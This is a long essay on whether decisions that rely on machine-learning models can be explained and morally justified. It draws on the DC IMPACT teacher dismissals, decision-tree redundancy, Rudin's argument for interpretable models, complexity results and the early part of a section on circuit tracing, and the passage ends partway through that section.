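# Explainability of machine-learning models and the moral justification of decisions based on them

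## What it means to explain an output and to justify a decision

A machine-learning model is a procedure that a computer has fitted to past data. It turns facts about a new case into a result, such as a score, a category or a piece of text. Banks use such models to help decide whom to lend to, and courts use them to help decide whom to hold before trial. Hospitals and employers use them too. A model is explainable to the extent that people can work out and say why it returned the result it did. Some models are simple enough to write on an index card, but others contain billions of numbers, and the engineers who built them cannot trace any given result to a reason they could state in a sentence. Whether an institution may still act on such a result, and what it then owes the person concerned, are questions for moral philosophy as much as for computer science.

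### The IMPACT scores

In 2009 the public schools of Washington, D.C., where only 8 percent of eighth graders performed at grade level in mathematics, introduced IMPACT, a system for evaluating teachers. For many teachers of mathematics or reading in grades 4 to 8, half of the evaluation was a "value-added" score, which the consultancy Mathematica Policy Research calculated from pupils' test results. The district dismissed teachers who received one "ineffective" rating or two "minimally effective" ratings in a row. In July 2011 it dismissed 206 teachers. According to the Washington Post's breakdown, quoted in *The Controversy of IMPACT* (Peterson, 2011), 65 of them had an ineffective rating that year and 141 had their second minimally effective rating.

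Sarah Wysocki, a fifth-grade teacher, was among them. Classroom observers had given her excellent ratings, but a low value-added score outweighed them (Education Week, 2012). More than half of her pupils had come from a school under investigation for an unusual number of erasures on its tests, a sign that somebody may have corrected the answers. If the earlier scores were inflated, her pupils would appear to have regressed in her class. She appealed, and the district upheld the dismissal. Another teacher, Sarah Bax, asked the district how it could justify judging people "by a measure for which you are unable to provide an explanation". *The Right to Explanation* (Vredenburgh, 2021) starts from that question.

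Retellings of the case tend to make the model both bigger and darker than it was. Of the 165 teachers whom the district dismissed in 2010, only 26 belonged to the group with individual value-added scores, according to The Hechinger Report's *Accountable to whom*. In 2012–13 the test-based model covered about 440 teachers out of roughly 4,000, as Ujifusa (2014), in *D.C. Discloses Mistakes in ‘Value Added’ Scores*, reported. Vredenburgh calls the model complex and proprietary. Yet Isenberg and Hock (2012), in *Measuring School and Teacher Value Added in DC, 2011-2012 School Year*, set out the method for anyone to read, and it is a multiple regression, a standard statistical technique. For each pupil it computes an expected test score:

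expected score = b₀ + b₁ × (last year's score in the subject) + b₂ × (last year's score in the other subject) + … + b₈ × (last year's attendance)

The terms in between stand for free school lunches, reduced-price lunches, limited English, a specific learning disability and other disabilities. A teacher's value added is roughly the average actual score of her pupils minus their average expected score. Suppose that pupils like hers typically finish 5 points above the city average. If her class finishes only 3 points above it, she is 2 points below the average teacher by this measure. Mathematica then adjusted for luck in the earlier test, put the grades on a common scale, and pulled the estimates of teachers with few pupils towards the average.

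Isenberg and Hock also noted that teachers with similar scores are statistically indistinguishable and that the regression cannot correct for unmeasured differences between pupils. The adjustment for luck would not have helped Wysocki much, because it deals with chance errors, not tampering at one school. DC Public Schools was less guarded in its handbook for teachers, the *Value-Added Guidebook 2013-2014* (2013), writing that the score helps to show "what the teacher did, apart from everything else". IMPACT is still in use. DC Public Schools has posted guidebooks for 2026–27, and a working group on teacher evaluation will meet on 14 December, according to DC Day Night's *Notice of Meeting of DCPS Educator Evaluation and Performance Working Group* (2026).

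### Models, outputs and decisions

The numbers b₀ to b₈ are parameters, meaning numbers inside a model that help determine its results. Software found the values that best fitted the test scores of some 19,000 pupils, so nobody at Mathematica chose them. In machine learning, this fitting is called training.

Models differ in how they use their parameters. Suppose a man named Dunne applies for a $10,000 loan at a bank that uses a decision tree, a model that sorts applicants by their answers to a sequence of questions. Dunne has missed a payment in the past year, and his debts take more than 40 percent of his income. The tree then outputs a number, say 23 percent, which is the share of past borrowers with the same answers who failed to repay. Training determined the questions, their order and the 40 percent threshold.

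The bank might instead use a neural network. The facts about Dunne enter as numbers and pass through layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies the numbers that reach it by its parameters, adds up the products, applies a simple operation (turning negative sums into zero, for instance) and passes the result to the next layer. A network is usually called "deep" if it has more than one layer between input and output (Müller 2025, *Deep opacity in AI*). Training starts with more or less arbitrary parameters and adjusts them a little at a time to reduce the errors on past cases. The trained network need not have a parameter that stands for missed payments or one that stands for debt. Lazar estimates in *Legitimacy, Authority, and the Political Value of Explanations* that the largest models represent billions or even trillions of relations between variables.

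Whichever model the bank uses, the 23 percent is an output, meaning what the model returns for one case. The refusal is a decision, meaning what a person or institution does about someone because of an output. Somebody at the bank chose the cutoff, say 15 percent, that connects the two. Washington had more steps: a score, a weight of one half, a rating, and a policy of dismissing people with certain ratings. Officials wrote every step after the score. Why Dunne's score is 23 percent is therefore a different question from why the bank turns down people who score 23 percent, and the bank can answer the second without knowing how the model works internally.

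### Opacity

A model is opaque to someone who cannot trace its outputs to reasons. Opacity has three common causes, which require different remedies.

One obstacle to explanation is secrecy. Lazar's example is COMPAS, a program that informs decisions on pre-trial detention in the United States and whose workings its maker, Northpointe, keeps secret. Disclosure would remove this obstacle. Another is lack of technical training. According to the National Academies, outside reviewers found most of the documents on IMPACT on the city's websites, but a regression report is little use to a reader who doesn't know what a regression is. Education Next's *Value-Added* complained of calculations "understood only by insiders and assorted experts". Even informed outsiders could describe the formula differently. The Hechinger Report's *Were some D.C. teacher dismissals based on flawed calculations*, working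 from the district's guidebook, described a pupil's growth as this year's score minus last year's, and objected that this requires a test with one scale running across the grades. Isenberg and Hock instead describe a calculation that standardises scores within each grade and uses last year's score as a predictor. The remedy for lack of training is teaching, or an expert who will go through the calculation with the teacher.

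The remaining cause is complexity, which neither disclosure nor expertise removes. Lazar points out that trained models often lack the mathematical regularities that let people reason about a formula. In a formula with those regularities, a little more income changes Dunne's risk a little, and always in the same direction. In a complex model, an extra $10 may make the risk jump, or income may count in his favour up to some level and against him above it. Researchers can describe how neural networks operate in general, but Lazar writes that they adjust a particular network's settings until it does well on their tests, without knowing why it works.

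The standard definition of opacity comes from the philosopher Paul Humphreys, whom Müller quotes. In paraphrase, a process is epistemically opaque to a person X at a time t if, at t, X does not know some element of it that is relevant to knowledge. Opacity is therefore relative to a person and a time. The same regression was opaque to Bax when she wrote to the district and transparent, or nearly so, to the statisticians who ran it, and it could have become less opaque to her with time and a tutor. Taken literally, the definition is also very strict, since hardly anybody knows every relevant element of anything. Müller prefers a later version by Durán and Formanek, in which the process is opaque if X cannot access and survey all the steps of its justification. A process can be opaque under this version but not under Humphreys's. An engineer at Dunne's bank could print out every parameter of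 the network, and in that sense know all its elements, but still be unable to survey them as steps towards a conclusion.

Müller also grades opacity by who does not know the reasons for an output. Opacity is "shallow" if the institution could find out the reasons but the affected person cannot, "standard" if the experts do not know them either, and "deep" if the experts could not find out even with their best efforts. The IMPACT model's opacity was shallow. The best-known complaint against an unexplained measure is therefore not evidence about complex models, and much of what went wrong in Washington could also have gone wrong with simple arithmetic.

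### Four answers to "why?"

Lazar defines explaining something as giving an audience information that lets it reach a justified understanding, not just a feeling of having understood. What counts as enough depends on what the audience wants to do with it. Suppose Dunne receives his refusal and asks why. The bank could answer in four ways, all of which could be true together.

It could describe the mechanical cause. The software combined the figures on his form with its parameters, arrived at 0.23, compared this with 0.15 and printed a letter. Such an answer may be complete without mentioning anything that counts in favour of refusing him. Vredenburgh gives the example of a woman who fails to collect a friend from the airport because she is ill. The illness explains the failure, but it was not a reason she acted on.

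It could give the motivating reason, the consideration on which an agent actually acted. The loan officer may have refused because the score was above the cutoff and she trusts the score, or because she disliked Dunne's accent and used the score as cover. The letter would read the same in either case, which is one reason people ask for more than the letter. A scoring model has no motivating reasons, since it does not take anything to count for or against lending. Müller therefore directs the demand for explanation at the people who use a system, who should be able to explain the decisions they made with its help.

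A normative reason is a consideration that counts in favour of an action whether or not anyone acted on it. If Dunne's debts already take half his pay, another loan would probably ruin him and lose the bank its money. This counts in favour of refusing even if the officer never opened his file. If she refused him in good faith because of a score that the software had computed from another man's file, she had a motivating reason but no corresponding normative reason. Müller thinks that a refused applicant who asks "why?" wants reasons that justify the refusal, rather than causes. That seems true of most applicants, though one who only wants to get the loan next time may be satisfied with a cause he can change.

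Finally, the bank could state the rule it applied, which is to refuse everyone who scores above 15 percent. This assures Dunne that the bank treated him the same as other applicants. With the decision tree, the bank can also state the rule in terms of his finances, since it refuses people who have missed a payment in the past year and whose debts exceed 40 percent of their income. He can check both facts and perhaps change them. With the neural network, the bank can still state the cutoff, but it has no comparably short statement of how the score is produced. A correctly applied rule may still be a bad one, so the bank again needs normative reasons, this time for the rule itself. Vredenburgh, who argues that people have a right to explanation, includes such reasons in what institutions owe them.

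Writers do not use these words uniformly. Lazar counts both motivating and justifying reasons as "normative explanation", whereas Vredenburgh keeps the term for reasons that actually favour the action. Her usage is safer because an officer's prejudice can be a motivating reason for a decision without justifying it.

### Believing an output and acting on it

"Justify" is also ambiguous. Epistemic justification is what makes a belief reasonable, such as the belief that Dunne's risk of default is 23 percent. A good track record might be enough for this, and it is enough according to reliabilism, the view that a belief is justified if the process behind it usually yields true beliefs. Moral justification concerns how the bank treats Dunne, including what makes it permissible to refuse him and what the bank could say to him in its defence.

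It can be wrong to act on an output even when the output is well supported. Suppose the bank's model is very accurate, and Dunne's score is high because his pharmacy records, which the bank bought without his knowledge, show that he has begun treatment for cancer. The bank has good reason to believe the score, but it still wrongs him by using it. The refusal is wrong, and not only the purchase of the records, because it is how the bank profits from information it should not have had. Lazar defends the broader principle that good aims are not enough to make the use of power permissible. Those who hold power must also follow proper procedure and have the authority to use it, except where the moral importance of the task is overwhelming.

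A decision can also be morally justified when believing the model's output is not. Suppose that another of the bank's models flags a payment of $8,000 from Dunne's account as fraudulent, and that only one such flag in twenty is correct. It would be unreasonable to believe that the payment is fraudulent, but it is permissible to hold it for an hour and telephone him, because the average loss at stake is $400 per flag and the delay does him little harm. The bank still relies on a well-supported belief that one flag in twenty is correct, and moral justification probably always depends on some evidence. But the evidence here concerns the error rate and the stakes, and it falls far short of what would justify believing the output.

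Mathematica's miscalculation of 44 scores for 2012–13 illustrates both kinds of justification. According to Ujifusa, 22 teachers were rated too low and 22 too high, and one teacher lost her or his job as a result, whom the district then tried to reinstate. Officials may well have been reasonable to believe the score at the time. They had a motivating reason, and nothing in the published account suggests that they misapplied their rule. But they lacked a normative reason, because the poor result they were responding to did not exist. The teacher could not have discovered this from the general formula, and needed to see the calculation for the particular class.

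Bax's question implies this argument: a district may dismiss a teacher based on a score only if it can give her a reason; a reason for the dismissal must include a reason for the score; nobody can give a reason for the score; so the district may not dismiss her. The meaning of each premise depends on the sense of "reason". If it means a cause, the claim that nobody can give one is false of IMPACT and of any small decision tree, and it is true of a large network only in that the cause is too long for anyone to survey. If it means a motivating reason, officials can have one even though the model has none, and it is unclear why theirs must include a reason for the score. If it means a normative reason or a rule, whether the premises hold depends largely on whether that reason or rule has to mention the facts of the teacher's own case or may simply cite the score. Which of these four (cause,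 motivating reason, normative reason or rule) does the moral justification of a decision require, and which can people still supply when the model is opaque?

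## Why even small models resist plain-language reasons

A bank can't meet the demand for reasons simply by choosing a small decision tree. The tree reaches each output through a path of questions and answers, but an applicant's path may be too long to follow and may list facts that made no difference to the output. Even a short path without irrelevant facts doesn't explain why its questions and thresholds are good ones. Making the tree smaller helps with length but does much less to solve the other two problems.

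### Length

If every question has two answers, a full decision tree of depth d (d questions on each path) has 2^d paths. Depth 4 gives 16 paths and depth 10 gives 1,024. Nemecek, Pevny and Marecek limit their trees to depth 4 in *Improving the Validity of Decision Trees as Explanations* (2024), partly because a tree of that size still fits on a sheet of A4. Someone who wants to know the bank's whole policy has to read every path, but an applicant needs only her own, which gets one question longer with each added level.

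In *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019) tested how well people could work out a model's output for a given case by hand, which is called simulatability, and how well they could say what the output would be after a small change to the case. They give a defence attorney as an example of someone who needs both abilities. She may want to check that a client's risk score is correct, and then argue about how much it would change if one fact were different.

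The researchers recruited 1,000 people online and analysed the 930 who passed a simple addition test and said they had really tried. Each participant worked with a decision tree, a logistic regression and a neural network, in random order. A logistic regression multiplies each input by a parameter and adds up the results, much as the IMPACT model did, then converts the total to a number between 0 and 1. The neural network had only one hidden layer of three units. Participants saw the tree as a flow chart and the other two models as worksheets, with a blank for each multiplication and each sum. The data were synthetic and had two, three or five features labelled only with letters, so participants could not draw on knowledge of the subject. Half of the correct answers were "yes", so guessing would succeed 50 percent of the time.

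Slack and colleagues measured the work involved by counting the operations a computer performs to get from the input to the output. A decision tree takes three operations per question and two at the end, so a path with 5 questions takes 17 operations and a path with 10 takes 32.

| Model | Worked out the output | Worked out the output after a change | Got both right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 77% | 77% | 64% |
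| Logistic regression | 64% | 62% | 46% |
| Neural network | 60% | 54% | 36% |
| Guessing | 50% | 50% | 25% |

These figures overstate how many participants could do the calculation, because some correct answers were lucky guesses. If everyone who could not do the calculation guessed, a success rate of 77 percent means that only about 54 percent could do it. The corresponding shares are about 27 percent for the regression and 20 percent for the network. This correction is crude, since a person who makes an arithmetic mistake is not guessing, but it fits the last column fairly well for trees and regressions. Participants' success on the changed inputs for the network was statistically indistinguishable from chance.

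For trees, accuracy fell as the operation count rose. Slack and colleagues found no clear trend for the other two models, possibly because the counts they tried did not vary much. Participants took longer as the count rose for all three models, and some spent more than 30 minutes on a network with three hidden units.

The experiment shows that ordinary people often cannot run even very small models by hand, and that trees are easier than the alternatives. It does not test whether people can give reasons for the output. A participant who fills in every blank of the regression correctly has traced the mechanical cause of the output, but she may still be unable to say anything about the case except that the total came out above 0.5. Using letters in place of real features made this worse, and a tree about debts and missed payments would presumably be easier to talk about. Slack and colleagues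 present the ability to run a model as necessary for interpretability, but not sufficient.

Longer rules do not always lead to more mistakes. Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) tested this in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* using decision sets, collections of if-then rules that a reader can scan for the one that applies. Participants recommended meals or medicines to imaginary aliens, a setting the researchers chose because nobody has prior knowledge of it. One rule might link sunny weather and a calm mood to certain foods. The researchers varied the number and length of the rules, how often the same condition recurred, and how many newly defined concepts the reader had to learn. According to Slack and colleagues' summary of the six studies, which had 900 participants in total, more complex rules slowed people down but did not significantly affect their accuracy.

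Lage and colleagues also found that the new concepts affected performance more than the repeated conditions did. The obvious way to shorten a long rule in plain language is to group several conditions under a name such as "unstable finances", but that name is a new concept whose definition the reader has to keep in mind.

Some people are reluctant to explain a decision tree in words, even when the tree is very small. For *EUCA*, Jin, Fan and colleagues (2021) interviewed 32 laypeople in the Vancouver area about ways of explaining outputs on house prices, diabetes risk, self-driving cars and bird species. Several thought the decision tree showed the decision process well, but some participants found a tree with two features and two layers confusing, and some would not use one to explain a decision to their families. Written rules seemed more natural but quickly became less appealing as they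 got longer, and one participant objected that a short rule for identifying a bird would fit many other birds. The interviews collected opinions about mocked-up cards and did not test performance, so they can't show how common the difficulty is, but they suggest that following a path through a tree and explaining it to someone else are different skills.

### Redundant conditions

Suppose a bank approves small loans to anyone who owns a home or has a steady income. Its decision tree first checks whether the applicant owns a home. If so, the output is "approve". If not, the tree checks income, and the output is "approve" if the income is steady and "refuse" otherwise. Ms Reyes rents her flat and has a steady income, so her path through the tree is "no home and steady income, therefore approve".

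As a description of the route through the tree this is correct. As a reason it is odd, because it makes renting look like part of the case for lending to her. In fact her income alone settles the matter. Had she owned a home, the output would have been the same. Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2020), in *On Explaining Decision Trees*, discuss a tree of exactly this form and define what the applicant should get instead, which is often called a sufficient reason. Let f be the model and v the case. A set S of features is a sufficient reason for the output f(v) if

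- every possible case x that agrees with v on all the features in S has f(x) = f(v), and
- no smaller set contained in S has this property.

For Ms Reyes, S contains only income. The four possible applicants compare as follows.

| Owns a home | Steady income | What the path lists | Sufficient reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Home | Home; also, separately, income |
| Yes | No | Home | Home |
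| No | Yes | No home, steady income | Income |
| No | No | No home, no steady income | Both facts together |

The path for the applicant in the top row has a different defect. She has two sufficient reasons, and the path mentions only the one that the tree checks first. If the bank asked about income first, every decision would stay the same, but her path would mention income instead of the home. Ms Reyes's path would lose its idle fact, and the path of a homeowner without a steady income would gain one. So the "reason" depends partly on the order of the questions, which has no effect on who gets a loan.

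This can harm applicants who are refused. A stricter bank might require both a home and a steady income, and again check the home first. An applicant with neither would get the path "no home, therefore refuse", which is a true sufficient reason. But if he bought a home and reapplied, the bank would refuse him again, this time because of his income.

Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2022) prove in *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees* that for some rules, no tree can avoid the problem. One such rule has m yes-or-no features and outputs 1 if at least one of them is "yes". Whatever feature a tree checks first, a "yes" settles the output, and a "no" leaves the same rule with one feature fewer. This repeats down to the last feature, so the tree must contain a path with m − 1 answers of "no" followed by a single "yes", although that "yes" is sufficient alone. The proof assumes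 that the tree is correct for every possible case and has no pointless questions. With 20 ways to qualify for a loan, someone who qualifies only under the last one the tree checks gets a path with 20 facts, 19 of them irrelevant. This happens even though the tree has only 21 paths and no smaller tree represents the rule.

The authors also show that a tree has no redundancy only if each of its paths is already a sufficient reason, and they argue that few learned trees will meet this condition. Their measurements on public datasets support this. They built trees with two learning programs, one of which was designed to produce interpretable trees. On average, 32.1 percent of the paths in that program's trees contained at least one redundant feature, compared with 46.9 percent in the other's. All 24 trees that they took from textbooks, surveys and other papers also had at least one redundant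 path.

Even algorithms for optimal sparse trees, which try to make a tree as accurate and as small as possible, produce redundant paths, meaning paths that contain a fact that makes no difference. In published examples, between 55 and 75 percent of the paths were redundant. One tree for predicting reoffending had only five paths, and three of them were redundant. The excess can be much larger in deep trees. In a tree for thyroid data, one path of length 40 shrank to conditions on five or six features.

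Redundancy is easy to remove, however. A program can go through the features on a path one at a time, let each take any value, and check whether a path with a different output becomes reachable. If none does, the program can drop that feature from the explanation. The result is exact, and the model doesn't change. Izza and colleagues needed an average of 0.06 seconds per tree to do this for one learning program and 0.29 seconds for the other.

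*Leveraging Predictive Equivalence in Decision Trees* (2025) goes further by rewriting the whole tree as a simplified logical formula that does not depend on the order of the questions. The first bank's tree would become "home or steady income", whichever question came first. *Efficient & Correct Predictive Equivalence for Decision Trees* (2025) objects that the method has to solve a very hard minimisation problem, and that its time and memory grow exponentially in the worst case. This is unlikely to matter much for a tree that fits on a page. A more lasting difficulty is that one case can have many sufficient reasons. Izza and colleagues found 39 for a single path of length 10, each using two to four features. All 39 are correct, but an applicant presumably wants one or two, so somebody has to choose, and logic alone does not determine which ones to give.

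### The missing rationale

Suppose the path through the decision tree is short and has no redundant conditions. The tree places Dunne in a high-risk group because he has missed a payment in the past year and his debts exceed 40 percent of his income. He accepts both facts but asks why the threshold is 40 percent. The path includes the threshold but no reason to justify it.

CART, a standard tree-building method from 1984, compares possible questions and cutoffs, keeps the one that best separates the past cases, and repeats this within each resulting group. So the bank can tell Dunne that a cutoff of 40 percent divided its earlier borrowers into repayers and defaulters better than the alternatives the software tried. This explains where the cutoff came from, but it gives him a normative reason only if the pattern holds for borrowers like him and it is acceptable to treat him on that basis.

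A reason read off a small model may not hold very well. Nemecek and colleagues examined a tree trained on data about defendants in the United States, in which one path leads from "under 23" and "up to three prior offences" to the output that the person will reoffend within two years. On cases outside the training data, this path was right 60 percent of the time, so 40 percent of the people it described did not reoffend, although it sounds definite when read as a rule. They also compare two trees for another dataset that have similar overall accuracy. The least accurate path is right in 57.1 percent of new cases in one tree and 86.5 percent in the other. A person who lands on the weaker path gets an explanation in the same form as everybody else's, with no sign that it deserves less trust.

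In *Predictability and stability testing to assess clinical decision instrument performance for children*, researchers developing rules for children with torso injuries tried a consciousness score both as a continuous measure and with different cutoffs. The choice made very little difference. This supports the rules' reliability, but if several cutoffs work equally well, the data provide no reason to prefer the chosen one. For a child whose score lies between two of these cutoffs, the choice may determine what the rule recommends.

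This doesn't necessarily make a threshold indefensible. Voting ages and speed limits are also somewhat arbitrary, and officials can defend having a line somewhere in a sensible range without proving that it belongs exactly where it is. They work out the reason for the rule themselves. A bank could do the same for the 40 percent threshold, for instance by showing that households above roughly that level cannot absorb a month without pay. But an employee might look at the tree, think of a plausible story and present it as the rationale without checking it. Readers may also supply a rationale themselves. Some of Jin and colleagues' participants thought the rules on the cards were instructions that people had given to the system, and anyone who believes that will naturally assume that somebody had a reason for them.

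### Rudin's case for interpretable models

The best-known proposal for dealing with opaque models is not to use them where much is at stake. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, wants institutions to use interpretable models from the start, instead of building an opaque model and then a second model to explain it. She denies that "interpretable" can have one definition for all purposes, but it usually means that the designers have restricted the model's form so that people can use it or so that it fits something known about the subject, such as that risk should never fall as missed payments increase. For data in tables, she often favours models with very few elements, since people can handle only about seven at once. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) makes the same argument and expresses doubt that an opaque model is ever necessary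 for a high-stakes decision.

Rudin's argument depends on three premises. The first is that high-stakes decisions call for reasons that match what the model computed. The second is that interpretable models supply such reasons, whereas explanations from a second model may not match the original model's computation. The third is that interpretable models are as accurate as opaque ones, or nearly so. If all three are true, it is hard to see what could justify using an opaque model, because the institution could have had about the same performance and reasons people can read.

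Rudin's main example is COMPAS, short for Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions. Courts and parole boards in the United States use it to estimate the risk that a person will be arrested again, and in the Loomis case of 2016 the Supreme Court of Wisconsin allowed judges to consider it in sentencing. It uses more than 130 factors. She reports that a list of three if-then rules, using only age and the number of past crimes, predicts rearrest equally well. An algorithm called CORELS found the rules by searching the data, although they look as if a person wrote them.

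A short list also leaves less room for data-entry errors. If clerks mistype 1 percent of entries, about 73 percent of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one error (1 − 0.99^130), compared with about 2 percent of forms with two. In slides for a talk, Rudin (2021) mentions Glenn Rodriguez, who lost his chance of parole because of a miscalculated COMPAS score. According to Rudin, COMPAS also doesn't consider how serious the current crime is, and judges are supposed to add this themselves, though many may not know it. If the model had only three rules, a judge could see the omission at once.

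Rudin calls a model a "black box" if it is too complicated to understand or if a company keeps it secret. COMPAS is secret, but outsiders do not know how complicated it is. The comparison therefore shows that secrecy and a very long questionnaire did not make COMPAS more accurate than a short list of rules. That is a serious fault in COMPAS, but it does not show that a short list can match the best complex model. Rudin explains courts' continued use of COMPAS largely in commercial terms, since a company can charge for each prediction from a secret formula but could hardly charge for predictions from three short rules.

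The claim that interpretable models supply reasons also needs qualification. *No silver bullet* argues that people cannot find correct and irreducible explanations just by inspecting these models, so the models must themselves be explained. The results on redundancy support this. But the objection weakens Rudin's position only to a limited extent, because a program can compute an exact sufficient reason for a tree's output in a fraction of a second. Izza and colleagues themselves conclude that this ability to compute reasons quickly, rather than the look of the printed path, justifies calling trees interpretable.

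The missing rationale is a more serious problem. A rule that counts a defendant's youth against him is easy to read, but reading it does not settle whether youth is a fair reason to keep someone in jail. Readability still helps, because his lawyer can only argue about the use of age if she knows that the output depends on it.

### The dispute over an accuracy cost

Rudin calls it a myth that models must give up accuracy to be interpretable. Her claim is strongest for structured data with meaningful features, such as a table with columns for age and missed payments. She writes that once analysts have prepared such data properly, deep networks and large collections of decision trees often do no better than much simpler models. She draws on her own work predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, where the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1 percent on a fixed dataset.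 Being able to read the models helped her team correct the data and discover false assumptions, which improved the predictions significantly. The most accurate models they found were simple.

This is a good reason not to judge the matter by a single run on a fixed dataset. It is a weaker argument against complex models, because a team could use a readable model to clean up its data and then train a complex one on the result. *Interpretable (not just posthoc-explainable) medical claims modeling for discharge placement* also refers to a myth, but acknowledges that opaque models can represent more kinds of patterns when there is plenty of training data.

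Nemecek and colleagues report that, on the two-year version of the COMPAS data, a shallow tree built with CART was right in slightly under 67 percent of cases. XGBoost, which combines many trees into one much less readable model, was right in slightly over 68 percent. The difference is small, at just over one percentage point, but it means at least 100 more errors per 10,000 defendants with the readable model. Whether reasons are worth that many errors is a moral question, which calling the trade-off a myth does not answer.

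The authors try to avoid the choice by attaching a separate XGBoost model to the end of each path of a shallow tree. Across their benchmark, this combination was at most 2.76 percentage points less accurate than XGBoost alone, and on the COMPAS data it was almost as accurate. In most cases the added model agrees with the tree, and the path serves as an explanation. In the others the added model overrides the tree, and the affected person again gets an output that nobody can explain in words. The people in this position may well be those with the most unusual circumstances.

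Other researchers reject the proposal for some fields. *Interpretable machine learning for genomics* argues that many real problems do not fit any intrinsically interpretable model, and cites the view that doctors must use whatever technology gives the best health outcomes on average, opaque or not. This objection concerns problems where the data has no table of meaningful columns, or has thousands of columns, so it does not contradict the finding for tables with a few meaningful columns.

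Images and free text are the clearest examples. Rudin accepts that deep learning has brought major gains in computer vision and that interpretability is much harder to define there, although she thinks designers can build in some forms of it without losing accuracy. The inputs are not themselves reasons. A photograph of a mole reaches the model as the brightness of many thousands of dots, and a patient would learn nothing from a path that ended "dot 4,031 is darker than 0.3, therefore malignant", however short it was. A tree could use features that mean something to a dermatologist, such as an irregular border, but somebody then has to judge whether the border is irregular. A dermatologist who does this can be asked what she saw, but if a deep network does it, the tree may be entirely readable while the fact it starts from remains opaque.

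## How far a deep network's output can be explained

Even if the bank has every parameter of a neural network, it may be unable to explain Dunne's 23 percent to him, because the parameters aren't labelled as debts or missed payments. Researchers have begun to work out what some of these numbers mean in language models, but so far they can explain only a small part of what happens in a large network, and what they find doesn't always count as a reason.

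### Scale

Suppose that Dunne's network performs ten million multiplications per applicant, which is modest for a deep network. A clerk who did one multiplication a second without a break would need about 116 days to do them all. Language models perform billions of computations for every word they write, according to Anthropic's post *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model*. A billion multiplications would take the clerk almost 32 years.

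After 116 days the clerk would have the complete mechanical cause of the output, 0.23. The main difficulty is understanding what the calculation means, since a computer can do it in a fraction of a second. Duede (2022), in *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery*, calls deep networks fully transparent as mathematics but largely unintelligible in meaning. He borrows three terms from the philosopher Zerilli. A model is tractable if a computer can run it, intelligible to the extent that people can work out what its parts mean, and fathomable to the extent that a person can immediately see how it gets from inputs to outputs. A large collection of decision trees is intelligible, because anyone can read any one of its questions, but nobody can fathom the whole. On Duede's account, a deep network is only tractable.

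### Concepts spread over many units

A record of a network's calculations would be more useful if each unit stood for one nameable thing. In many networks, researchers have found single units that seem to respond to several unrelated things. A well-known example is a unit in an image-recognition network that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation, called superposition, is that a network has to represent more concepts than it has units, so it spreads each concept over several units and uses each unit for several concepts.

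A toy network with two units shows how this can work. Suppose that a missed payment switches on unit A, a recent change of address switches on unit B, and self-employment switches on both. The two units can represent all three facts, provided that more than one is rarely true of the same applicant. An applicant who has both missed a payment and moved house switches on the same units as a self-employed one. Unit A has no single meaning, and somebody who sees only that it is on cannot tell whether the applicant missed a payment. Researchers therefore look for patterns across units that correspond to single concepts. They call these patterns features, but "internal features" is clearer, because the facts on Dunne's form are also called features.

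### How hard it is to compute a short reason

The bank could ignore the inner units and look only for a sufficient reason, a set of facts about Dunne that determines the output. Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, studied how hard it is to compute the shortest one. They compared three kinds of model with yes-or-no inputs and outputs: decision trees, multilayer networks, and linear models, which add up weighted inputs and check whether the total passes a threshold.

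| Question about one case | Decision tree | Linear model | Multilayer network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a sufficient reason with at most k facts? | NP-complete | Polynomial time | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Is this particular set of facts a sufficient reason? | Polynomial time | Polynomial time | coNP-complete |
| Would changing at most k facts change the output? | Polynomial time | Polynomial time | NP-complete |

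"Polynomial time" means that the work grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size. Nobody knows a polynomial-time method that solves every case of an NP-complete or coNP-complete problem, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. Σ₂ᵖ-complete problems are probably harder still. A proposed answer to an NP-complete problem can be checked in polynomial time, but checking one for a Σ₂ᵖ-complete problem is itself a coNP-complete problem.

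The linear model is easy to explain because each fact raises or lowers the total by a fixed amount. A program can rank the facts by how strongly they favour the output, then select them in that order until the rest could not reverse the output. In a network, the effect of one fact can depend on all the others, so no such ranking exists in general. To confirm that a set of facts is sufficient, a program may have to try every combination of the remaining facts, and 30 yes-or-no facts have more than a billion combinations.

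The shortest reason is hard to find even for trees. Izza and colleagues' program strips the redundant facts from a path in a fraction of a second, but it stops when it cannot delete anything more, and a different set of facts might be shorter. A bank with a tree could reasonably settle for the reason the program finds. With a network, even finding a reason that cannot be cut further is hard in the worst case, because the program has to check after every deletion whether the remaining facts still suffice.

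These results show that, on the usual assumptions, no program can quickly find the shortest reason for every output of every network. They don't show that Dunne's network is one of the difficult ones. If it has only 20 yes-or-no inputs, a program can test every set of facts. Each input is either held fixed, set to "yes" or set to "no", and a computer can check all 3^20 (about 3.5 billion) combinations. With 100 inputs, there would be about 5 × 10^47 combinations.

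The results also don't measure whether a person would understand the answer, so a linear model with 10,000 inputs counts as easy. Barceló and colleagues don't present their measure as the definitive notion of interpretability, and they point out that the ranking depends on the question. If the question is how many ways of completing a half-filled form would lead to approval, linear models are in the same hard class as networks, while trees remain easy.

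Later work mostly supports the ordering. *Even-if Explanations* (2024) finds that working out how much of a case could change without changing the output is also easier with trees and linear models than with multilayer networks. *Local vs. Global Interpretability* (2024) proves that, for trees and networks, selecting facts that suffice for one case, which is what Dunne wants, is harder than selecting facts that suffice for all cases.

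### Tracing an output through the network

A sufficient reason consists only of inputs. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to describe what happens between the inputs and the output. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) sets out one of their main methods, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Anthropic released in October 2024. In the second paper's introductory example, the model receives the words "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" and outputs "Austin". The researchers wanted to know whether the model internally represents the intermediate step, Texas, or simply associates Dallas with Austin.

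They begin by looking for internal features. They train a second network, called a transcoder, to reproduce what the original layers of units compute, and penalise it for using many of its own units at once:

training loss = reconstruction error + λ × penalty for active units

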